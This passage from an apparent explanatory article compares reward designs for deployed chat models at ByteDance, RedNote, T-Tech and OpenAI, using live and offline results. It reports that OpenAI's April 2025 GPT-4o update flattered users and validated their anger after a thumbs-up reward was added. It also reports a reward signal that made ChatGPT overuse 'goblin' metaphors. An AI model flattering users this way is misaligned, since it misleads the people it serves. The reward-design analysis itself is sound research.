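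In ByteDance's weighted sum, a hallucination subtracts three points, while each of the four quality scores adds at most one. A hallucinated answer that is otherwise perfect therefore ties with a clean answer that gets only 0.25 on each quality score. Under RedNote's gate, a clean answer needs about 60% of the false answer's usefulness to tie with it. The weighted sum is stricter here because ByteDance gave truth such a large weight.

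ByteDance tested two versions of OlaMind against the model it was already using. The main measure was the share of sessions that users marked as resolved.

| Version | Community support | Livestream questions |
|---|---|---|
| After the first supervised training | +11.8% | +8.1% |
| After all training | +28.9% | +18.4% |

Fewer users needed a human agent, too. The second row suggests that the later training helped, but it included another supervised stage as well as two rounds of GRPO. Gao and colleagues removed individual scores from the reward only in offline tests. Without the risk score, for example, the share of risky answers on their benchmark rose from 8.7% to 16.2%.

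ByteDance also has people check live conversations every day. They found critical business risks in fewer than 0.05% and hallucinations in fewer than 10%. These limits are more specific than RedNote's "minimal level", but the second still allows a false statement in almost one conversation in ten. A user can mark a session as resolved before finding out that the advice was wrong.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

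OpenAI has published much less about its Rule-Based Rewards in live use. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company had used them since GPT-4 launched, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to continue. It includes no measurements from live conversations, such as how often ChatGPT refused harmless requests before and after OpenAI adopted the rewards.

The company has disclosed more about two failures involving rewards that combined several signals. It did not say in either account whether those signals included rule-based checks, so the failures are evidence about combining scores in general.

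The first failure was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The live test was misleading because sycophancy can itself win users' approval. RedNote's test would be misleading in a similar way if searchers prefer answers that confirm what they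 already believe.

### Using separate scores to find a fault

A score vector should help engineers find out what has gone wrong in a live system, but published examples are rare. Wu and colleagues summarise the causes of user-reported failures but don't describe a case in which someone at RedNote noticed a low score, traced a live fault to its cause and fixed it.

ByteDance's results show how separate scores can help before launch. After the first round of GRPO, OlaMind's overall benchmark score was 79.7, up from 67.0 for the untrained model, but this masked a rise in its hallucination rate from 23.7% to 38.1%. The reward in that round had no hallucination score. The final round added one, along with the risk score and the coded checks, and the rate fell to 19.7%.

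T-Tech based its checks on experts' comments on 674 answers from an earlier version of the agent. The agent sometimes confused the sender of an invitation with the friend who received it, for example, or ignored a customer's frustration. The developers wrote 14 yes-or-no checks for recurring errors and kept the ten that each flagged more than 5% of the agent's answers and a clearly higher share of them than of human operators' replies. When these checks replaced a single score for following the rules, the hallucination rate on the offline benchmark fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of responses that addressed the customer's need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. Stoianov and colleagues introduced all the checks at once, so it is unknown which ones helped.

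The second failure OpenAI described is the clearest case of tracing a live fault to one reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts how ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Users had complained in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, and staff who examined its verbal habits found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. They later noticed that the "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

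Staff then compared how each reward signal had scored answers with and without these words on the same training tasks. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI removed that signal and filtered the creatures out of its training data. Finding the source would have been much harder if OpenAI had logged only a combined reward.

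The faulty signal was giving high marks, so no low score revealed the problem, and staff began investigating because of complaints and word counts. The habit of mentioning goblins had also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, so checking the signal only where it applied would have missed part of the damage. By the time staff found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding assistant's prompt telling it not to mention goblins.
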